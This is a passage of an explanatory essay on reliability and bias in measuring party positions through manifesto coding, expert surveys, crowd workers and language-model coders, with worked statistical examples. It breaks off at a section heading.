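standard error = 100 × √{[*r* + *l* − (*r* − *l*)²] / *n*}

For the New Zealand extract, *r* is 12/73 and *l* is 26/73, so the standard error is about 8 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly −35 to −3. Because *n* is in the denominator, a text must be four times as long to halve the error. Benoit notes that manifestos in the dataset range from 5 quasi-sentences to 5,000, so by this measure the scores range from very precise to nearly worthless. Before the 2009 paper, users of the data mostly treated all scores alike.

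The intervals are probably too narrow, for two reasons. First, the bootstrap treats every label as correct. If a coder has put 50 attacks on the government in the wrong category, the computer will resample those wrong labels, and the interval will be centred near the wrong score. Second, the bootstrap draws sentences independently, but under the Project's rules the labels of neighbouring sentences depend on each other. Headings guide the choice of category for whole sections, and empty sentences take the label of the sentences around them. A party that had dropped its pension section would have lost 25 units at once, which almost never happens when a computer draws sentences one at a time.

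The interval for the Conservatives extends about 5 points on either side of the score, while in the test with a reference of 25.2, the median coder was 19 points from the reference. The texts are different, so the numbers can't be compared exactly, but a user who worried only about the error shown by the interval could easily be ignoring the larger one.

The errors also affect research that uses the scores. If a researcher uses a party's score to predict its share of the vote, random error in the score makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because some of the apparent change in the score is noise that voters could not have responded to. With several predictors, an error in one can distort the estimates for the others in either direction. Benoit and colleagues estimated the random error for every category and scale in more than 3,000 manifestos and used the results to correct published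 findings. The replication page *CMP Random Error Estimates* lists the two studies they reanalysed, one by James Adams and colleagues on niche parties and the other by Simon Hix and colleagues on the European Parliament. It also provides the error estimates in a file that other researchers can merge with their own data.

In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, Michael McDonald and Ian Budge, one of the Project's founders, examine how large the errors in the Project's estimates are. They maintain that the estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide variety of research. They accept that all estimates carry some error, but argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error greatly overstates the data's reliability and that the other understates it. Their own method extends classical test theory, which treats every observed score as the sum of a true score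 and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. If party scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.9, the typical error in a single score would be 20 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 6 points.

With those invented figures, the data would be good enough to separate most left-wing parties from most right-wing ones, but too rough to show whether one party had moved by 5 points. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the Project and its critics. A comparison of socialists with conservatives across many countries can tolerate errors that would make a study of one party's gradual change unreliable.

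Classical test theory has more difficulty with repeated errors. Suppose that the coder for one country always puts opposition to unemployment under Labour Groups, while the coder for a neighbouring country always chooses Economic Goals. The first country's parties will all appear too far left relative to the second's at every election these coders handle. Because the scores are consistent, measuring reliability by consistency will make the coders' habits look like a real difference between the two countries.

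## Expert surveys and the placement of parties on scales

When manifesto scores look doubtful, political scientists often consult experts on the parties. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks specialists in each European country to place that country's parties on numbered scales, and publishes the average of their answers as each party's position. The experts draw on what they know from speeches, manifestos, parliamentary votes and the news, rather than reading a set text.

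An expert survey can't show how often readers disagree about a document. If one expert gives a party 4 and another gives it 7, they may have read the same manifesto differently, or one may have had in mind a speech that the other hadn't heard. An expert score also can't settle whether a summary of a manifesto is faithful. A right-wing party can publish a moderate manifesto, and a model that summarizes it as moderate has represented it correctly, even if experts place the party on the right.

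Researchers have studied in detail how people use scales in expert surveys and how an average can hide what they think. The same problems arise when judges rate summaries from 1 to 5.

### What the experts answer

*Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys* (Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, 2010) describes how the surveys ask experts to place parties on scales. Each question specifies the year, asks about the party's leadership rather than its members or voters, and explains the ends of the scale. The economic scale runs from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and the question describes parties on the economic right as wanting privatization, lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare state. Experts may skip any party or question they don't know well, since guesses would add noise.

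About 40% of the 629 experts the team contacted for the 2002 survey replied, as did 43% of the 632 contacted for 2006. The main questions received eight to ten answers per party on average. The 2002 data exclude Estonia because none of its 12 experts returned the questionnaire.

The survey has since grown. The codebook of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (2020) lists 277 parties in 32 countries and 421 experts for the 2019 wave. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports 279 parties in 31 countries and 609 experts for the newest wave, or about 20 experts per country, up from about 13. It adds that researchers who use language models to place parties still test the models against the survey's scores.

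Hooghe and colleagues measured how far the experts' answers for the same party spread around their average. The table converts the 2006 standard deviations into points on each scale. The last column gives the standard deviation that would result if experts chose every number equally often.

| Question | Scale | Spread among experts | Spread at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| General left-right position | 0–10 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
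| Economic left-right position | 0–10 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Cultural position, libertarian to traditional | 0–10 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Position on European integration | 1–7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Division within the party over Europe | 0–10 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Importance of Europe to the party | 1–4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Experts agree well about where a party stands in general. They agree much less about how important an issue is to the party, and the spread of their answers is more than half of what random answers would give. In 2002 the team asked which of eight European issues divided each party internally, but dropped the question because the answers were so unreliable.

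Some of the disagreement among experts comes from the parties themselves. Hooghe and colleagues found that experts' placements varied less for large parties and for parties that care about the issue, and varied more for parties that are split over it. A divided party sends contradictory signals, which two well-informed observers can weigh differently. Placements also vary less for parties at the extremes. These parties may be easier to place, but part of the effect comes from the limits of the scale, since experts cannot place a far-right party above 10.

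### Comparisons with other surveys and with manifestos

A small spread doesn't show that the experts are right. One check is to ask a different group of experts. Whitefield, Vachudova and colleagues (2006), in *Do expert surveys produce consistent estimates of party stances on European integration*, compared the Chapel Hill survey with one that Whitefield and his coauthor Robert Rohrschneider had conducted independently about nine months later. They chose Central and Eastern Europe, where many parties were new and small and experts were likely to struggle. The surveys had 57 parties in common, but only five experts took part in both. Their scores correlated at 0.96 for European integration, 0.87 for the common market, 0.87 for general left-right position and 0.86 for economic policy.

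These figures are high for two nearly separate groups who answered differently worded questions. They show that the experts weren't mostly guessing, but the experts could still have made the same mistakes, because both groups were largely academics who follow the same parties. Michael McDonald and his colleagues worry that experts infer a party's position from its family, so that a party with a socialist label gets left-wing scores on every subject. Whitefield and colleagues think this is less likely in Eastern Europe, where party families are looser.

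A correlation table comparing the Chapel Hill survey with a rival survey gives some reason for caution. The rival survey's scores for the common market correlate at 0.87 with Chapel Hill's scores on the same question, but at 0.90 with its scores for European integration in general. The difference is too small to mean much, but the specific question plainly added little to the general one. Perhaps parties that like the European Union also like its market, or perhaps experts knew a party's general attitude and inferred its view of the market from that.

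Manifesto scores are a more independent check. For 72 Western European parties, Hooghe and colleagues compared four measures of support for European integration: the Chapel Hill scores, those from a 2003 expert survey by Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, and two scores based on the Manifesto Project's labels. They used factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity that could explain why the measures rise and fall together. The Chapel Hill scores correlated with that quantity at 0.99, the Benoit and Laver scores at 0.92, and the manifesto scores at 0.60 and 0.65. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the measure has in common with the underlying quantity, which is 84% for the Benoit and Laver scores but only 36% and 43% for the manifesto scores. Results for 48 Eastern European parties were similar.

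Hooghe and colleagues infer from the correlation of 0.99 that their survey has a reliability of 0.97. That estimate is too generous, because a correlation so close to 1 means that the underlying quantity is practically the Chapel Hill score itself. The figures for the other measures are more informative.

The manifesto figures could be lower even if the Project's coders misread nothing. One of the two scores is the favourable share of all statements about European integration, so a manifesto with one friendly sentence about Europe and no hostile ones gets the maximum, as does one with fifty friendly sentences and no hostile ones. A manifesto can also differ from its party's position. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) added a third source, members of parliament who had placed themselves on similar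 scales. On left-right position, the politicians' answers matched the experts' scores better than they matched the manifesto scores, which were too close to the centre. On European integration, neither experts nor manifestos were clearly better. A coder can therefore follow the codebook faithfully and still produce a left-right score that the party's own politicians would reject.

### Ranking alike and scoring alike

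All of these comparisons use correlations, which show whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one expert gives every party three points more than another does, their scores correlate perfectly. Consistency, which means that experts rank parties alike, is therefore different from agreement, which means that they give the same party the same score. Psychologists often call consistency "reliability", but in content analysis "intercoder reliability" means agreement on labels.

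The *Appendix* (2018) to a paper called *When Experts Disagree* gives an example with three experts and three parties:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The experts are perfectly consistent, since all put A furthest right and C furthest left, with equal gaps. But they hardly agree at all. The usual measure of agreement about a single party is

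r_wg = 1 − S² / σ²

Here S² is the variance of the experts' scores, and σ² is what the variance would be if they did not agree at all. If no agreement means that experts choose each of the 11 numbers equally often, σ² is (11² − 1)/12, or 10. The variance of 10, 8 and 4 is 9.3, so agreement about Party A is only 0.07. Agreement is the same for the other two parties.

The result depends heavily on what "no agreement" means. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and so a variance of 2.25. Agreement is then 0.78 compared with random choice, which most researchers would call strong because it exceeds 0.7. But people who don't know an answer tend to choose the middle of a scale. If uninformed experts' choices would follow a triangular distribution that peaks in the middle, the expected variance σ² falls to 5.8 and the same scores give an agreement of 0.61. By this stricter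 standard, the *Appendix* reports average agreement of 0.55 in the Chapel Hill data. In each of four waves from 1999 to 2010, between 10% and about 17% of party-issue combinations had an agreement of zero. For instance, experts had no difficulty placing Germany's Die Linke on the left-right scale but practically no agreement about its position on multiculturalism or the environment.

Consistent experts are enough to show that one party is to the right of another, but not that it belongs at 7 on the scale. Similarly, a lenient judge could flag 10% of the summaries from five AI models as unfaithful and a strict judge 40%, yet both could rank the models identically.

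### Whether more experts give a more certain score

A survey normally reports its uncertainty as a standard error, the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. If 14 experts place a party and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√14, or 0.40. With 56 experts and the same standard deviation, it would be 0.20. Benoit and Laver calculated standard errors this way in their 2006 book *Party Policy in Modern Democracies* and concluded that using more experts makes the estimate of a party's position more certain.

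Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, reject this use of the standard error. Standard errors suit opinion polls, where researchers draw a random sample to learn what a population thinks. Teams running expert surveys don't choose experts at random, and they want to know the party's position, not the average expert opinion. A single expert who knew that position perfectly would be as good as hundreds. In an earlier paper, *Assessing the Measurement of Policy Positions in Expert Surveys* (2015), they point out that enough experts would produce a small standard error even if their answers were scattered evenly over the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, about 250 such experts would bring the standard error down to 0.20, making their average look twice as precise as that of the 14 experts who mostly agreed.

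Whitefield and colleagues had already set out a formula that shows what each side gets right. The expected squared error of an average is the square of the bias, meaning the error that experts share, plus the variance of the average, which falls as their number grows:

expected squared error = bias² + S²/n

If experts' placements of a party are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1.5, going from 14 experts to 56 cuts the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.04. If the experts place the party one point too far left on average, the same increase only cuts it from 1.16 to 1.04. Benoit and Laver are right that more experts reduce random error, which is what the standard error measures. Lindstädt and colleagues are right that the standard error leaves out shared error, but they go too far when they argue that extra experts add no certainty about the party's position. In their own simulations,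 extra experts made the estimates less noisy.

Lindstädt and colleagues argue that averaging experts' answers produces bias, partly because the scale has ends. Suppose that a party's true position is 9 and that five experts would place it at 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The mean would be 9, but the scale stops at 10, so the last expert has to answer 10 and the mean falls to 8.6. The median, or middle answer, stays at 9. They tested this with 100 simulated parties and between 5 and 20 simulated experts, who made random errors and used the scale in somewhat different ways. Over 1,000 runs, the median recovered the true relationship almost perfectly, while the mean was biased however many experts took part.

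The mean is an even worse summary when experts split into camps. On the economic scale, some experts placed France's Front National around 2 or 3 and others between 8 and 10. The average made it a centre-right party, although hardly any of them had placed it there. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar average, but its experts agreed that it was centre-right. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that such a split can arise when a populist far-right party favours subsidies and state intervention. It can look left-wing to a reader who goes by those policies, while most experts still see its economic programme as right-wing. Neither group is wrong, so this resembles a gap in a codebook more than a measurement error. Rovny and colleagues report that expert placements of Western Europe's radical right parties on this scale were still widely dispersed in 2024, possibly because the parties are deliberately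 vague.

Lindstädt and colleagues recommend the median or the most common answer instead of the mean. This works well when a few experts give stray answers, but less well when experts split about evenly. If eight experts give a party 3 and six give it 9, the median is 3. If two of the eight switch to 9, the median jumps to 9, while the mean moves only from 5.6 to 6.4. The median does better in their simulation of divided experts partly because the simulation treats the majority's view as the truth. For a party like the Front National, reporting both camps is more honest.

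When the median or the most common answer replaces the mean, at least two Chapel Hill parties swap ranks in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the wave and the scale. Lindstädt and colleagues also repeated a study by James Adams and others, who had found that citizens notice the same party shifts on Europe as experts do. The original estimated effect was 0.26. Allowing for disagreement among experts but keeping the mean reduced it to 0.21. It was 0.15 with the median and 0.11 with the most common answer, and neither was statistically significant. Some of that drop may come from the replacement measures themselves. Experts answer in whole numbers, so the median can miss a small real shift and exaggerate another, and this noise weakens any estimated relationship.

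### Correcting for different uses of the scale

Experts who see a party in the same way may still give it different scores, because one may use 7 for a position that another would score as 8. Comparing countries is especially hard, since each expert usually places only the parties of one country. If Danish parties score further left than American ones, the parties may actually be further left, or the experts in the two countries may use the numbers differently.

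Anchoring vignettes give all experts the same short descriptions to score. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025) used vignettes of three invented parties that experts had scored in Chapel Hill surveys in Europe, the Americas, Israel and Australia. Party A wants government to redistribute wealth, protect jobs and regulate business. Party B wants small government, privatization and low taxes. Party C wants welfare policies within a market economy.

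The vignettes are the only part of the survey in which every expert reads the same text. Only eight of the 682 experts who responded to them put the three parties in the wrong order, but experts from different places gave the parties different scores. North American experts placed Party C clearly further left than experts elsewhere did. Danish experts placed Party B further right than others, probably because small government looks more radical from a country with a generous welfare state. Readers can thus understand a short text in much the same way and still score it differently.

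The researchers then modelled each expert's score for a party as

score = shift + stretch × true position + error

An expert with a positive shift places all parties too far right, and one with a stretch above 1 exaggerates the distances between them. Because all the experts scored the same invented parties, a computer can estimate both numbers for each expert and remove their effect from the scores for real parties. Latin American experts placed parties slightly too far right and North Americans slightly too far left. Israeli experts exaggerated the differences between parties (average stretch 1.17), while Australians understated them (0.95). The experts' own politics mattered little, although de la Cerda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found ideological bias in almost 16% of the experts in Benoit and Laver's survey.

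Across 434 parties in 48 countries, the raw and corrected scores correlate at 0.992. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correction moves the average party by 0.02 and the most affected one by 0.10, which is about one point on a ten-point scale. Most researchers can therefore use the raw scores. But a correlation across parties from communists to libertarians will be high even if some of them are noticeably misplaced, and the correction shifts American Democrats enough to matter in a comparison with European parties. The correction also can't fix a factual mistake about one party, and it assumes that experts use the scale the same way for invented and real parties.

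Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that measures democracy around the world, relies on item-response models, which also estimate how reliable each expert is. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, illustrate these models with a question about political killings by the state. Experts rate each country and year from 1, for systematic killings, to 5, for none. In the model, every country has a true level of freedom from such killings, which each expert perceives with some error. The expert then chooses a category according to personal cut-off points, so one may choose "frequently" where another chooses "occasionally" for the same perceived level. From the ratings, the model estimates each expert's cut-offs and the size of their errors, and gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. To make ratings comparable across countries, V-Dem asks many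 experts to rate a second country, or several others for a single year.

In Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations, these models beat simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale, and did about as well when experts didn't differ. That is a good argument for using them, but they can estimate an expert's reliability only by comparing that expert with the others. If most experts make the same mistake, the model will rate one who avoids it as less reliable and give that expert less weight.

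### Placing parties on concrete statements

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people what they think of a list of policy statements and show them which parties have the closest views. A coder first has to record each party's position on every statement, such as "Government spending should be reduced in order to lower taxes". This is much closer to judging faithfulness than giving a left-right score is, because the coder has a definite claim and usually a document to check it against. The coder can also record that the party has no opinion. Coders can still disagree, however. If a manifesto promises lower taxes but doesn't mention spending, one coder may infer agreement and another may record no opinion.

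*Three sides of the same coin* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) describes how euandi, an application for European Parliament elections, placed 411 parties in 28 countries in 2009, 2014 and 2019. The organizers invited each party to place itself on a five-point scale for every statement and to document its answers. Country experts also placed each party and asked it for more evidence wherever the two placements differed. If the party didn't respond or the disagreement continued, the experts decided. The Dutch application Kieskompas introduced this method in 2006, and *Combining strengths of methods of party positioning to counter their weaknesses* (Krouwel and Elfrinkhof, 2014) explains the reasoning behind it.

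A party knows what it meant, but before an election it also has a motive to claim the popular answer, so it is sensible to ask it for evidence. This only works if parties take part. About 40% did in 2009 and just over half did in 2014 and 2019, with lower rates in Central and Eastern Europe. The experts placed the remaining parties based only on their own reading.

Kostas Gemenis and Carolien van Ham compared this method in 2014 with party self-placement, ordinary expert surveys and the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see the group's answers without names and may then revise their own. Gemenis (2015), in *An iterative expert survey approach for estimating parties' policy positions*, used it with experts who coded party texts for a German application, and argues that it reduces random error and bias from disagreement. Gemenis, Mendez and Wheatley, in *The reliability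 and validity of the iterative expert survey approach*, describe its use in EUvox, an application for the 2014 European elections. Anonymity spares experts from having to give way to a confident colleague, but they can still see where the majority stands, so their final agreement isn't independent.

The different methods produce noticeably different positions. LSE EUROPP's *How voting advice applications can be used to study the positions of political parties* (2021) reports how the methods correlate on economic policy, cultural policy and European integration. The euandi positions correlate with the Chapel Hill scores at about 0.75 on average. Manifesto scores correlate with the euandi positions at between 0.47 and 0.58, and about as weakly with the Chapel Hill scores. Even a correlation of 0.75 means that two sources share only about 56% of their variation.

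The remaining difference can arise without any misreading, because the three projects record different things. The Manifesto Project mostly records how much space a party gives to a subject, euandi records answers to particular statements, and Chapel Hill records a general impression. A coder who finds no position on a tax in the manifesto and an expert who remembers the leader's speech about it can both be right. With euandi, a second reader can often settle such a case by checking the passage that the party or the experts relied on, but a Chapel Hill score comes with no passage to check.

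## Crowds and language models as coders of political text

Nearly every programme in the Manifesto Project's dataset has had only one trained reader, partly because trained readers are scarce and expensive. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, asked whether many untrained readers could code the texts instead. They paid online workers to code British manifestos one sentence at a time and compared the results with those of experts. Language models have since made extra readings far cheaper, and political scientists now argue about whether they still need human coders.

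### Many readers for each sentence

The 18 Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos from 1987 to 2010 contain 18,263 sentences. Coders decided whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. They then rated economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social ones from very liberal to very conservative. Benoit and colleagues avoided the Project's 56 categories because experts had applied them unreliably and nobody could explain them clearly to untrained workers.

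Four to six experts, all political scientists or doctoral students, read every sentence. In the crowd, 1,488 workers from 49 countries made 215,107 judgments, at least five per sentence. Workers had to label eight of ten test sentences correctly before they could start. The platform mixed more test sentences into the job and removed workers whose accuracy on them fell below 80%.

Six experts read the same 5,444 sentences and agreed unanimously on the policy area of only 35%. The article reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.93 for policy area, but its own table of counts gives 0.46. Two experts picked at random gave the same label to 68% of the sentences, and they would agree on 41% by chance, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 0.46. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence belonged to either economic or social policy at all. When two experts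 both chose one of these areas, they chose the same one 94% of the time.

Crowd and expert scores matched much better for whole manifestos. Across the 18 manifestos, the published scores correlated at 0.96 for economic policy and 0.92 for social policy. Both groups detected Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. On economic policy, each set of scores correlated at 0.91 with separate expert surveys. On social policy, the correlation with those surveys was 0.82 for the experts' scores and 0.74 for the crowd's.

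The method is also easy to repeat. In another test, workers coded what eight British parties had written about immigration in 2010. A second run two months later gave party scores that correlated at 0.93 with those from the first.

### What averaging cancels

A noisy set of labels can give a precise score because a manifesto has about a thousand sentences. Suppose that a document has *m* sentences and that *k* people rate each one. Their errors can be of three kinds: a bias *b* that affects the whole document, misreadings of a particular sentence that all its readers share, and slips by individual readers. If the second kind has a standard deviation of *s* and the third a standard deviation of *r*, and these errors are independent, then

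expected squared error of the document's score = *b*² + *s*²/*m* + *r*²/(*mk*)

If five readers score each of 1,000 sentences, *s* and *r* both equal one point, and there is no bias, the typical error is about 0.035 points. For a single sentence it is about 1.1 points, and adding readers can never bring it below 1. Someone checking whether one sentence in an AI summary is faithful therefore gets little of the benefit from averaging that made the crowd's manifesto scores so good.

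As in expert surveys, averaging does not reduce the bias *b*. One source of bias is knowing who wrote a text. The supplement to *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2015) describes a trial in which 36 experts and master's students rated 120 sentences with and without the manifesto's title. Seeing the title widened the gap between the Conservatives and the other parties. On the economic scale, the gap widened because coders rated the other parties' sentences further left, while their ratings of Conservative sentences hardly changed. A thousand coders who all saw the title would probably share this bias, so the team hid the titles from the crowd.

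Some systematic differences remained. In the supplement's scores, the crowd placed 16 of the 18 manifestos further towards the liberal end of the social scale than the experts did. The average difference was 0.8 points for Labour but only 0.2 for the Conservatives, so the crowd saw a wider gap between the two parties. The experts aren't necessarily right, and some of them had designed the scale. But hiring more workers would not have shown which group was right, and the high correlation between the two sets of scores doesn't reflect the difference.

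Benoit and colleagues also used a scaling model that corrects for readers' habits. It resembles the item-response models that V-Dem uses for its experts. For each reader and sentence, it calculates

*μ* = *χ*(*θ* + *ψ*)

where *θ* describes the sentence, *ψ* is the reader's bias and *χ* is the reader's sensitivity to differences between sentences. One such value, *μ*₁, measures how economic the sentence seems to the reader, and another, *μ*₂, how social it seems. The probability that the reader labels it economic is exp(*μ*₁)/[1 + exp(*μ*₁) + exp(*μ*₂)]. If *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0, that probability is 58%. For a reader with the same sensitivity whose bias raises *μ*₁ to 2, it is 79%.

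The model can therefore discount labels from a reader who codes too much text as economic but, like V-Dem's models, it can't detect a habit that all the readers share. Using the model also made little practical difference, since simple averages of the crowd's ratings correlated with its scores at 0.96 and 0.97.

### Fourteen studies recoded by people and models

*How to train your stochastic parrot* reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched expert and crowd coders at much lower cost. Most tests of this kind count a model as wrong whenever it differs from a human label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) instead asked whether models disagree with people more than people disagree with one another.

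They chose one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. The texts range from UN speeches to messages by participants in a laboratory election. Coders only had to say whether the concept was present. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, coded every text without discussing it. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same codebooks. Few of the original codebooks were available, so the authors drafted new ones from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help and then checked them.

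Agreement among the three students varied enormously, as these six studies show:

| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Alpha is low for commercial issues partly because the label is rare. On emotive rhetoric, the students agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

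Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into an easier and a harder half by human alpha. In the easier half, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with the students of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the harder half, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These models therefore all at least matched the students in the harder half. In the easier half the best of them did too, but the weakest fell well short, so it is too broad to say that "recent models" did as well as people.

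A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each label 80% of texts correctly and make their errors independently. With yes-or-no labels, they agree on 68% of texts, while a model that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 80%. When people agree little with each other, a model may therefore be more accurate than any of them, though it could also score well by sharing their habitual mistakes.

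### Texts that divide everyone

Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether people and models have trouble with the same texts. They set one student aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They measured how often each model agreed with the student set aside, repeated this for each student and averaged the results. Averaged over the 13 models, agreement fell from 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones in the easier half of the studies, and from 0.81 to 0.65 in the harder half.

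The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the students. The measure was Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. It is zero if they all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the easier half, impurity averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were not. A split of 11 models to 2 gives 0.26, so most of the models usually gave the same answer even on texts that divided the students.

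This pattern would be hard to explain if everyone made random slips at the same rate on every text, because a disagreement between two students would then not help predict what the third student or a model would do. Some texts must be harder than others for both people and models. But a hard text can still have a right answer. It may require knowledge that most readers lack, or contain a negation that they overlook. When a concept is rare, many of the clear texts will also have nothing to do with it, which makes the contrast larger.

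Specialists also had trouble with the same texts. Five political scientists with relevant expertise each coded 20 texts from one of two studies, one on climate security and the other on the fiscal conditions of World Bank loans. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. Two specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time on the first group but only 60% on the second. Agreement between specialists and models fell from 90% to 56%. Each study contributed only ten texts to each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. A lack of expertise evidently wasn't the main reason for the disagreement.

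The 165 crowd workers, who coded 20 texts each, agreed with the students less than the models did. They also disagreed more among themselves on texts that divided the models. The contrast with the 2016 crowd is less surprising given that Benoit and colleagues had workers apply a short set of rules and judged them mainly by their scores for whole manifestos. Individual crowd labels were noisy in both studies.

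Nakamura and colleagues also had models and students code 100 of Benoit and colleagues' manifesto sentences using the original instructions. The original experts agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.45, which is consistent with the kappa of 0.46 from the published counts. On this task, the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with those experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, with an alpha of about 0.44.

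### A better codebook

In one study, students coded whether advisers to American presidents in Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts with mixed content. When the students coded the same texts again, their alpha rose to about 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the codebook and could be reduced by rewriting it.

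The students' improvement is probably somewhat inflated. They wrote the new rules after coding these texts, so they could have remembered difficult cases and reached a shared understanding that the rules don't fully express. The models had no such advantage, and their agreement with the students also rose, which is better evidence that the wording mattered. Testing the rules on new texts would show whether they work beyond the cases that inspired them. Detailed rules only help a coder who can apply them, and two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

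### What equal agreement leaves open

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human and model coding are "observationally equivalent", and that researchers should not automatically side with the human when the two differ. The second claim is well supported, since the students so often disagreed with one another. The evidence for equivalence is weaker.

The students had no training or practice round, and the authors acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Matching the students is therefore easier than matching the coders a well-funded project would use. This is less of a worry because, in three studies, the students disagreed with the original coders no more than with one another, and in two further studies with detailed codebooks, their reliability was similar to that of the original coders. Samples of 100 texts are also small. If two coders agree on 85 of 100 texts, the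 95% interval for their agreement rate runs from roughly 78% to 92%, and alpha is even less certain when a label is rare.

More fundamentally, models that agree equally often with human coders can make very different errors. Suppose two people look for negative campaigning in 50 passages from a left-wing party and 50 from a right-wing one. Each labels 90 passages correctly, and they make their errors independently, so they will agree on about 82. Two models also make ten errors each. The first model's errors are scattered at random, while the second model's are all right-wing passages falsely labeled as negative campaigning. Both models will agree with each person on about 82 passages. The first leaves the comparison between the parties roughly intact, but the second adds 20 percentage points to the share of right-wing passages labeled as negative campaigning.

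Models sometimes make errors of this kind. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) recounts a study by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four language models apply 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. A conventional classifier trained on the human labels had this problem for only one. In another set of transcripts, all the models treated negation as a sign of rejection, although negation weakly predicted attraction in those transcripts.

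Shared errors also limit a procedure that Nakamura and colleagues recommend, in which several models code every text and people review the ones the models disagree about. This finds gaps in a codebook efficiently, but if the models all make the same mistake on a text, they will agree and people won't be asked to review it. The procedure also has people code a small random sample by hand at the start, which is more likely to expose such mistakes.

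Agreement can also look high because researchers have left out the difficult cases. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders*, tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. However, a post entered the test only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had all given it the same label. Haman states that the results apply to clearly classifiable posts. They show that cheap models can code easy posts almost perfectly, but not how well models handle posts that people would disagree about.

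### Whether models follow the codebook

A model can give the right label without using the definition in the codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One American project counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while another coding scheme excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of the word will label these rallies the same way under both schemes, so it must be wrong under one of them.

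Halterman and Keith tested for this with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. They added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some of the documents. A coder who follows the rules should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present. In another test, they swapped the category names so that each stood above the wrong definition. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, did badly on the elephant test and got worse after the swap. In one comparison, a model did better with the names alone than with the definitions included.

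Manifestos were especially difficult. With 142 possible labels, the better model scored only 0.21 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. Mistral 7B labeled one sentence about education funding as welfare expansion "or" education expansion, although the codebook excludes education from welfare. Training on human-coded examples raised Mistral's F1 from 0.15 to 0.38 on manifestos and from 0.53 to 0.82 on violence in Pakistan.

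These scores come from small models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests on the same Pakistani material, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the study's own three coders averaged 0.46. But the elephant test and the swapped names are still useful because they can show whether a model follows a label's definition or its everyday meaning. Agreement can't show this, because the two lead to the same answer on most ordinary texts. A judge of summaries could likewise apply an everyday idea of "faithful" and agree with people on most sentences, yet ignore a rule about outside knowledge.

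### How a choice of model changes a finding

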